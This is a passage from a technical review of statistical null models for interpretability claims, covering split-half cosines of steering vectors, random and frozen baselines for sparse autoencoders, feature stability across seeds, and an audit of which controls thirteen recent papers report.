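*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses split halves in this way to judge the cosine between directions for false negatives and false positives. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies them to 1,036 concepts, computing directions from 500 stories per side in each half. It also measures each concept's similarity to its nearest neighbour across halves, so that shared noise cannot inflate that similarity. In all three models tested, every concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so even the most similar concepts have distinguishable directions.

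Two independent estimates of an unchanged direction should have a cosine at the split-half value, while unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0. Varshney mistakenly treats the split-half value as a "noise floor" and argues that a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a model and its quantized copy, which stores the weights with less precision, is evidence of preservation only if it is well above that value. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees, so the two directions are very similar. Because the sample size is missing, it is unclear only whether the remaining 5 degrees are noise or a real change.

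Varshney's own experiment tested this on another model, using 89 prompts per class. The cosine between the refusal directions of the original and quantized models was 0.9999 for 8-bit weights and 0.965 for 4-bit weights. Split halves within the 4-bit model had a mean cosine of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so 0.965 is three standard deviations below the mean, too low for noise to explain. Quantization to 4 bits therefore rotated the direction slightly. The evidence for this is stronger than three standard deviations suggests, because the original and 4-bit directions came from the same prompts and so share much of their error.

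Even when the cosine between two steering vectors is well above chance and corrected for noise, it is a weak predictor of behaviour. Raj measured how steering one behaviour changed another, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours, at seven depths in four models. The cosine between two steering vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this change. The p-value was 1/5,040, the smallest possible when permuting seven behaviours. When Raj used the absolute values of both quantities, the correlation was 0.04. The cosine therefore helped somewhat to predict whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another, but barely helped to predict the size of the change.

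## Random baselines for sparse autoencoder features

An SAE finds tens of thousands of directions without labels, so researchers can't build a null model by shuffling labels, as they can for a steering vector made from labelled examples. They can instead randomise the language model to test whether a score depends on what that model has learned, or randomise part of the SAE to test whether the score depends on what the SAE has learned.

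### How researchers train and score an SAE

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x into feature activations z₁, …, z_m, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where each d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and b is a fixed vector. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. If the directions could have any length, training could lower the second penalty just by shrinking each z and stretching each d. Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

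Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. If half of them do, guessing scores 0.5.
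- Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing replaces some feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score averages two rates: how often the model then places Paris in Japan, and how often other facts about Paris stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5.

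### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
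| Re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Noise of the same kind | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. The interpretability scores separated them better in small models, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference. Another common score measures how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace activations, but it can't help with this comparison because a random model predicts badly with or without the replacement.

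Much of the argument depends on the random versions being closer to the trained model than to the control. That is a low standard, since the control gives a word such as "paper" a different vector each time it occurs, so no feature can track even a single word. The interpretability score is also insensitive in other ways. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with only four active features reconstructed activations clearly worse than standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

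Entropy, which measures how many different tokens activate a feature, did separate the trained models from the random ones. It is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, and is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, because the control also had high entropy. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

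A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* noted that all three features shown for the random model in an early version of the study responded to single tokens, and that the scoring procedure may explain part of the result. These features are real, but like the sentiment information in the random BERT, they come from the text rather than from training.

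Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that random layers preserve sparse structure in the input. If the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. The second is that random networks create sparse structure. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network made even Gaussian data easier to describe with few features. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more.

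### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
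- A frozen encoder makes each feature respond to a random direction. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

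| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance (0.5) in one-feature probing but only about a quarter in editing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each score is a form of search that makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

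Across two SAE types, three layers and five baseline variants, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the nonsignificant results do not show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

The editing scores for the other two layers provide little evidence about SAEs. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely above the score for an edit that does nothing. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.50, yet its editing score was 0.485.

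The strength of the baseline also depends on which part of the SAE is frozen. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder alone determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so it gives a weak null model for these two scores. Freezing the encoder gives a better null model, and it scored lower, with only about 30% of its features above 0.7 in interpretability. Those high-scoring features are less surprising given how often annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT.

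Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two other scores in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite, failed several reliability checks, and that the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in reconstruction and editing, but it is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees during training. At that limit, the direction is 0.8d₀ + 0.6e, where d₀ is the starting direction and e can be any unit vector perpendicular to it, depending on training.

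Suppose the model has a true feature f. In 2,304 dimensions, f is almost perpendicular to any given starting direction, so e can be close to f and the SAE can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with f. That is 29 standard deviations above the mean of zero for random directions. If the SAE uses the closest of its 73,728 starting directions, which has a cosine of about 0.09 with f, it can reach 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction. This is correct, but it only rules out a decoder direction that coincides with the feature. A decoder direction can still have a large component along the feature. The random part may also do little harm, since isotropic directions had much smaller effects on GPT-2's predictions than directions along which activations vary.

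Their results with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters. With isotropic starting directions and no movement, the editing score was 0.56 and explained variance was 0.43. Allowing each direction to turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) raised them to 0.68 and 0.69, closing about three quarters of the editing gap between the frozen and the fully trained decoder. The probing score did not improve (0.67 without movement, 0.64 with it), as expected, because it depends on the encoder.

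### A test with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the true features when the data is synthetic. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs that also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last of which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. All three of these SAE types still explained about 67% of the variance. This is possible without recovering the true features, because 20 well-chosen vectors from a random dictionary of this size could probably also explain well over half of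 the variance. In matching pursuit, the first vector alone would remove about 12%.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The share of features recovered understates how much these SAEs found, because the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all feature activations at the frequencies used here, while the rarest occur about three times in a million inputs.

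TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. The synthetic features were independent, unlike those of a real model, so the test shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with the wrong features, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### The chance level of a nearest match

To decide whether an SAE has recovered a feature, researchers usually find the decoder direction closest to it. Even a random dictionary gives a positive cosine similarity this way, as in a vocabulary search. The nearest of 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine near 0.35 with the feature, about 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

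About 5% of features would have a match above 0.40 by chance, and the best of all ten million pairs would be near 0.49. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore safe, but an average of nearest cosines is hard to interpret without comparing it to the chance baseline of 0.35. On another synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues report averages of 0.31 to 0.44 for the three weaker SAE types with 20 active features, but they don't report a chance level. An average of 0.31 would be below chance in 100 dimensions but far above it in 2,304.

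Real activations have more dimensions, which lowers the chance level:

| Setting | Dimensions | Features | Nearest cosine in a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 100 | 3,200 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.07 |

These values are correct if the directions are isotropic. If the directions in the GPT-2 row had an effective dimension of only 50, the chance level would rise from 0.14 to about 0.5.

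### Features shared across seeds

If an SAE finds a model's true features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one in the other SAE to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

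By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% agreement, but for a dictionary of only 15 features, so its result is weak evidence about dictionaries of ordinary size.

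Paulo and Belrose chose a threshold of 0.7 because the matched cosines formed two groups, one high and one low. They did not base it on a comparison with random dictionaries, but it is far above the chance level of 0.15 for Pythia-160M. Below the threshold, a feature can be related to its partner without counting as shared. Even a match well above chance can be useless as evidence that two features mean the same thing. One pair in their examples had a cosine of 0.44, about 12 standard deviations above zero, but one feature was described as abbreviations in legal citations and the other as punctuation marks.

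Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Pythia-160M partly because this criterion was looser and did not require the encoder vectors to match.

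They also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, although descriptions of the features could still score well. Agreement across seeds thus distinguished a trained model from a random one where automated interpretability did not. The collapse may seem odd if random models yield simple single-token features, which should be easy to find again. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has three times as many tokens as the SAEs had features, so each SAE has to select or combine tokens.

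Unstable features still share some structure across SAEs. The subspace they span in one SAE also captured much of the variation among the unstable features of another, so the SAEs seem to cover the same region of the space but divide it up differently. In a synthetic test, features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did. Removing unstable features barely affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity.

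Stable features are not necessarily correct. In GPT-2, JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs with similar explained variance, but in synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered far more of the true features. Good reconstruction does not guarantee stability either. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares agreement across seeds with a random-dictionary null. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the null.

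### Similar directions and similar effects

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same decoder direction but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but be active together, even when the SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions is therefore not enough to determine whether two features do the same thing.

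Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one SAE's feature from a model's activations, then separately removed the matching feature learned by another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

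| Pairing | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Matched features, DINOv2 layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) |
| Matched features, SigLIP layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) |
| Matched features, DINOv2 layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |
| Match in an SAE with a frozen random decoder | 0 of 3,200 in each setting |
| Match in an SAE trained on Gaussian data | 0 or 1 of 2,560 in two settings |
| Matches shuffled among features | 0 of 4,608 in total |

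All three nulls are easy to beat, even though the Gaussian data were covariance-matched, because a random or shuffled partner rarely points in nearly the same direction. Pairing each feature with its second-closest counterpart would be a harder test of whether the best match is special.

The usual threshold of 0.7 is also too low for this purpose. At the layer where the features are removed, the relative squared difference between their contributions is

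1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible value is 1 − c²ρ². It can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 would therefore miss this limit even if they were always active together.

Later layers can change the result, but this calculation correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for about 99% of pairs. In DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed. A threshold that excludes chance matches can still admit many pairs of features with different effects.

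### Shared starting points and different models

Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random directions. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between layers. In a JumpReLU SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained, most decoder directions were still close to their starting values after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

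Shared initialization can inflate similarity substantially. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting direction and otherwise move independently, their cosine with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would almost pass the usual threshold even though training gave them nothing in common. Using different seeds avoids this, but both seed studies trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, so they do not measure how much features depend on the data.

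The activation spaces of different language models have different axes, so researchers have to match SAE features across models by their activations on the same texts. Shuffling the texts would be a weak null model because a feature that responds only to "papers" can arise even in a random transformer, and two random models with such a feature would match almost perfectly on it. Researchers comparing trained models should therefore run the same matching procedure on randomised ones, to show how many of the shared features come from the text alone.

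## Which controls published papers use and omit

Thirteen papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers use these controls. Each bases at least one claim on a similarity score. The papers were chosen by topic, not at random, and come from both companies and universities. They cover persona and emotion directions, token lists, and comparisons between layers, attention heads or models. Six of the thirteen concern emotion, so counts from this group do not show how common a control is across the field.

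### Cosines between traits

*PERSONA* (2026) compares the steering vectors of personality traits to check that the traits are independent. It takes strongly negative cosines between opposing traits as confirmation that the traits are opposites. But if the same two sets of texts define both traits, one vector is the other with its sign reversed, and their cosine is −1 whatever the texts contain.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) treats a cosine above 0.5 between two trait directions as strong overlap. It makes only those pairs perpendicular, because making all the traits perpendicular had weakened steering. Whether 0.5 is high depends on how the directions were built. Like the "anger" and "sea" vectors earlier, two meaningless directions typically reach 0.5 if they share a comparison set as large as each direction's own set.

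*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, which is 19 standard deviations above zero under an isotropic null. But "evil" and "impolite" vectors may also resemble each other, since both contrast bad behaviour with good. The cosine between an early "evil" vector and the final "impolite" one would show how much of the 0.3 is specific to the trait. The study uses random and shuffled-label controls for steering effects but not for cosines, and with only three seeds per control, the p-value can't be below 0.25.

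*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) includes a control for its similarity measurement. It measures how much of a positive–negative sentiment direction lies within the space spanned by eight emotion directions, and compares this share with the share for random spaces of the same rank. In 4,096 dimensions, an isotropic random eight-dimensional space would contain 0.2% of the sentiment direction on average. If real directions used only 50 dimensions equally, the space spanned by eight unrelated directions would contain 16% on average. Directions for eight unrelated topics, such as cooking or sport, would therefore be a stricter baseline than random ones.

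### Token lists and nearest neighbours

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score each SAE feature by its effect on its own top tokens. They list the 20 tokens that the unembedding scores highest for a feature, amplify the feature, and measure how likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. Keeping only high-scoring features raised the number of listed tokens in each steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of features instead, ten for each subset size, brought no significant improvement.

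This control shows that the selection works, but it does not compare features with arbitrary directions. A random direction also promotes the tokens on its own list, because the list contains the tokens that have the largest dot products with it. Scoring random directions the same way would show how much of a feature's score comes from this effect.

Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, an independent steering benchmark, but only part of it comes from feature selection. The original AxBench paper reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE steering in two layers. Arad and colleagues' own features scored 0.293 and 0.387 before selection and 0.546 and 0.470 after it, so selection multiplied the scores by 1.9 and 1.2.

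*LatentLens* describes an image patch using the text whose activations are closest to the patch's activation. A judge model accepted at least one of the top five descriptions for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. But the judge could also accept a description of something elsewhere in the image, and the descriptions come from captions of everyday photographs, so descriptions from a different image would sometimes fit too. Having the judge rate such swapped descriptions would give the chance level.

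An update from November 2026 shows that a missing correction can also hide a result. Three models had scored poorly in some layers because a few hub vectors were the nearest neighbours of most patches, regardless of the image. Standardising each coordinate removed the hubs, and the share of interpretable patches then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% in all layers.

### Attention heads and layers

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much two attention heads in GPT-2 read from or write to the same directions. Each head uses a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space. The score is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, so it ranges from 0 to 64. For two random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the mean score is m²/d, which is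 5.33 here, and the standard deviation is only 0.11.

The null is so narrow that almost any systematic overlap between heads would be significant. The researchers advise caution about such tests because even the kind of pairing closest to the null had a visibly different spread. Their better evidence comes from heads with known functions. Ranking pairs by the new score found those heads with an average precision–recall score of 0.395, compared with 0.265 for an older measure. The older measure barely beats chance, since 36 of the 144 heads have known functions and a random ranking would therefore score about 0.25.

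*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies CKA to emotion vectors from different layers of the same model and treats values near 0 as a sign of unrelated structure. But a transformer adds each layer's output to the vector it received, so neighbouring layers resemble each other even before training. An untrained network would show how much similarity the architecture alone produces.

### Correlations with human ratings

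A correlation across n emotions is a cosine between two centred lists of numbers, which have n − 1 free dimensions. The chance level therefore depends on the number of emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) correlates the main directions among six emotion vectors with human ratings. Between two random lists of six numbers, the absolute correlation averages 0.375 and exceeds 0.81 about 5% of the time.

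*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) relates three learned dimensions to ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and corrects the p-values for multiple tests. However, its method, CEBRA-Behaviour, uses labels to arrange the points, so a suitable null would shuffle those labels and relearn the dimensions.

The worked examples below cover the other three papers. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of that study on Gemma 2 27B. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) interpreted steering vectors by their top tokens.

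### The controls side by side

The table lists the controls reported alongside each score. The researchers may still have run a control marked "Not reported", and it may appear in an appendix or the released code.

| Paper | Claim | Score | Null | Draws | Search repeated under the null | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PERSONA* | Traits are independent or opposed | Cosine | Not reported | – | Not reported | Unrelated traits extracted in the same way |
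| *Activation-Space Personality Steering* | Some traits overlap strongly | Cosine above 0.5 | Not reported | – | Not reported | Directions from shuffled labels |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Early persona vectors resemble final ones | Cosine | Not reported for cosine | 3 per control, for steering only | Not reported | Final vectors of other traits |
| *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* | Emotion space contains sentiment | Share of direction | Random spaces of equal rank | Not reported | Not needed: separate test sets the layer | Spaces of unrelated topics |
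| Wang and colleagues | Vectors encode risk or safety | Related tokens in top ten | Not reported | – | Not reported | Blind reading of control vectors |
| Arad and colleagues | Selected features steer better | Listed tokens in output | Random feature subsets | 10 per size | Not reported | Random directions |
| *LatentLens* | Image patches match text | Accepted descriptions | Not reported | – | Not reported | Descriptions from other images |
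| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Heads share subspaces | Squared cosines | Random subspaces | None: formula | Not reported for top 20 pairs | Null based on real weights |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Emotion geometry persists across layers | CKA | Not reported | – | Not reported | Untrained network |
| *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | Geometry follows human ratings | Correlation, six emotions | Not reported | – | Not reported | All 720 orderings of the ratings |
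| *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* | SAE-based space follows human ratings | Correlation | Corrected p-values | – | Not reported | Refit on shuffled labels |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Geometry follows human ratings | Correlation, 45 emotions | Not reported | – | Not reported | Shuffled ratings, static embeddings |
| Hollowell | The same holds in Gemma | Correlation, 45 emotions | Shuffled ratings, static embeddings | 5,000 shuffles | Not needed: original study sets the layer | Embedding groups against Claude's |

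Four of the thirteen compare their main score with a random baseline, and none reports repeating a search under the null.

### A well-controlled case: emotions in Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean. The strongest direction of variation among the resulting vectors correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings of 45 emotions, and the second strongest correlated at 0.66 with arousal ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this result surprising and expected that a simple embedding model might show similar structure.

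Hollowell tested this expectation on Gemma, where the two correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. None of 5,000 shuffles of the ratings reached either value, which gives p = 1/5,001. Hollowell then replaced the activations with the static input embeddings of the words in the stories. The valence correlation was still 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 in layer 31.

With 45 emotions, a correlation of 0.48 would itself be significant, at p ≈ 0.001. The shuffles therefore show that the geometry follows human ratings, but the embeddings show that much of it comes from the words in the stories.

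Arousal rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 in layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it. That conclusion may be too strong, because these figures use only the second component. In layer 26, the second component alone gave 0.41, but the second and third together gave 0.71. Combining them might raise the figure for the embeddings too.

Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten groups and compared them with Claude's, using an index that averages 0 for random groupings and equals 1 for identical ones. The average agreement was 0.66, almost as high as the 0.69 between two runs of the grouping algorithm on Gemma. But the stories given to the two models had the same author and covered the same emotions. The embedding groups agreed with Gemma's layer-31 groups at 0.48. Hollowell doesn't report how well the embedding groups agreed with Claude's, which would show how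 much of the match between the models comes from vocabulary.

One further result needs a null model. Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on every token of other texts. For each pair of emotions, the correlation between these activations closely followed the cosine between the vectors (r = 0.907). For vectors u and v and activations with covariance Σ, the correlation across tokens is

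uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

If the activations vary equally in all directions, this equals the cosine between u and v, whatever the vectors mean. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, but the agreement could still be high by chance. The variance shares in Gemma imply that cosines between emotion vectors typically have a magnitude of about 0.3. If the activations have an effective dimension of 50, chance adds fluctuations of about 0.14, and meaningless vectors with the same mutual cosines would score about 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.14²) = 0.91. Applying the same random rotation to all 171 vectors would test whether the agreement depends on their meaning, because the rotation removes their meaning but keeps their mutual cosines.

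### A missing control: the tokens of a safety vector

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between safe and risky options, without labels showing which was which. The models could then describe their own attitude to risk. Fine-tuning trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and the researchers averaged the vectors it added to the activations. They judged by hand that the top ten tokens of these averages in layers 20 to 29 were often related to safety or risk.

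The ten words printed for a safety vector include six for reducing or lowering, in several languages, and two forms of "caution". The other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when". Counting only the caution words as matches gives 20% of the list, while counting the reduction words as well gives 80%.

The safety vector's token scores provide almost no evidence of a match, so the case for it rests on the theme of the listed tokens. The scores run from 0.08 to 0.07, and the paper's description suggests that they are cosines. Gemma 3 12B has 3,840 dimensions and about 262,000 tokens, so the top ten tokens for an isotropic random vector should score from about 0.074 to 0.064. A vector for Tokyo, whose tokens the researchers call uninterpretable, scored from 0.072 to 0.059.

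Random tokens would rarely include words for caution, so their presence is probably not an accident. But they could come from the subject of the training questions rather than the preference the model learned. To test this, one could train the same adapter on the same questions with safe and risky answers chosen at random, extract vectors from all ten layers, and mix their token lists with the real ones for judges who do not know which is which. If the control lists also contained words for caution, the vectors would reflect only that the questions were about risk.

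A simpler check, which needs no training, would be to count safety words in the risky vectors' lists and risk words in the safety vectors' lists. If each kind of word were about equally common in both, the lists would reveal the topic but not the preference.

### When an intervention changes behaviour

Several of these papers also change a model's activations and observe the effect. One could argue that these experiments make a null model for the similarity score unnecessary, since a vector that reliably produces the predicted behaviour has passed a harder test.

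The chance level of cosine similarities hardly matters when a claim is only about behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that their adapter added almost the same vector at every token, with cosines close to 1. This could happen without any learning, because activations share a large offset and even a random linear map turns similar inputs into similar outputs. But adding one extracted vector on its own reproduced some of the behaviour that fine-tuning had caused, which supports the claim that a constant vector can produce that behaviour.

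In intervention experiments, vectors can also serve as controls for one another. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 emotion vectors while it chose between activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score, a rating computed from these choices, by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well a vector's activation had predicted Claude's preferences without steering. All the vectors came from the same procedure and had the same strength, so general disruption cannot explain why some raised the score and others lowered it.

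This still does not show that the "blissful" vector represents bliss. The emotion vectors differ strongly in valence, and a single pleasant–unpleasant direction could produce the whole pattern. Removing that direction from every vector and steering with the remainders would show whether the individual emotions matter.

Very different vectors can also have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors with different random seeds and found low cosine similarity between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early persona vectors still steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. A vector's effect on behaviour therefore does not show that its direction is the unique representation of a concept.

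Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make this argument with the slogan "Validation is not identification". They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which activating a perpendicular direction changed behaviour just as the supposed feature direction did. They found that eight of ten papers they examined used a validation score, fully or partly, in place of the assumptions that a causal claim needs. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had a section on those assumptions. That figure means little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear.

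The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a feature's top tokens correctly describe what activates it but not its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues studied an SAE feature that was active on the word "primary" and whose top tokens were all versions of that word. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

A test of what a vector carries needs a control that matches the vector in everything except content. Shan (2026) built such a control in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*. Shan took the difference between a model's activations for "the number before 3" and "the number after 3". Adding this difference to the activation for "the letter after i" should change the answer from j to h. The controls were 32 random vectors of the same length and a difference computed for the wrong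 operation. The wrong-operation difference comes from the same kind of prompt, so a vector must be more than number-related and the right length to beat it.

Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations in advance and corrected for all of them. Five passed on the first dataset and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Chance may not explain every failure to pass on both, because fewer combinations were accurate enough to be tested on the second dataset. The one success also concerns a single model, so it is more useful as an example of a strict test than as evidence of how models generally work.

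### The weakest acceptable null

A claim that credits a similarity to training needs an untrained network as an additional baseline. Even without such a claim, each kind of similarity should beat at least the null in this table:

| Claim | Weakest null it should beat |
|---|---|
| Two directions are related | Both directions recomputed from shuffled labels, with any shared comparison texts still shared |
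| A direction matches certain words | Random directions with the mean and covariance of real ones, after the same search and the same reading |
| Two representations are alike | One model's inputs shuffled, with the best pair of layers chosen again |
| A learned feature matches a human concept | Concept labels shuffled among the inputs, with the best feature chosen again |
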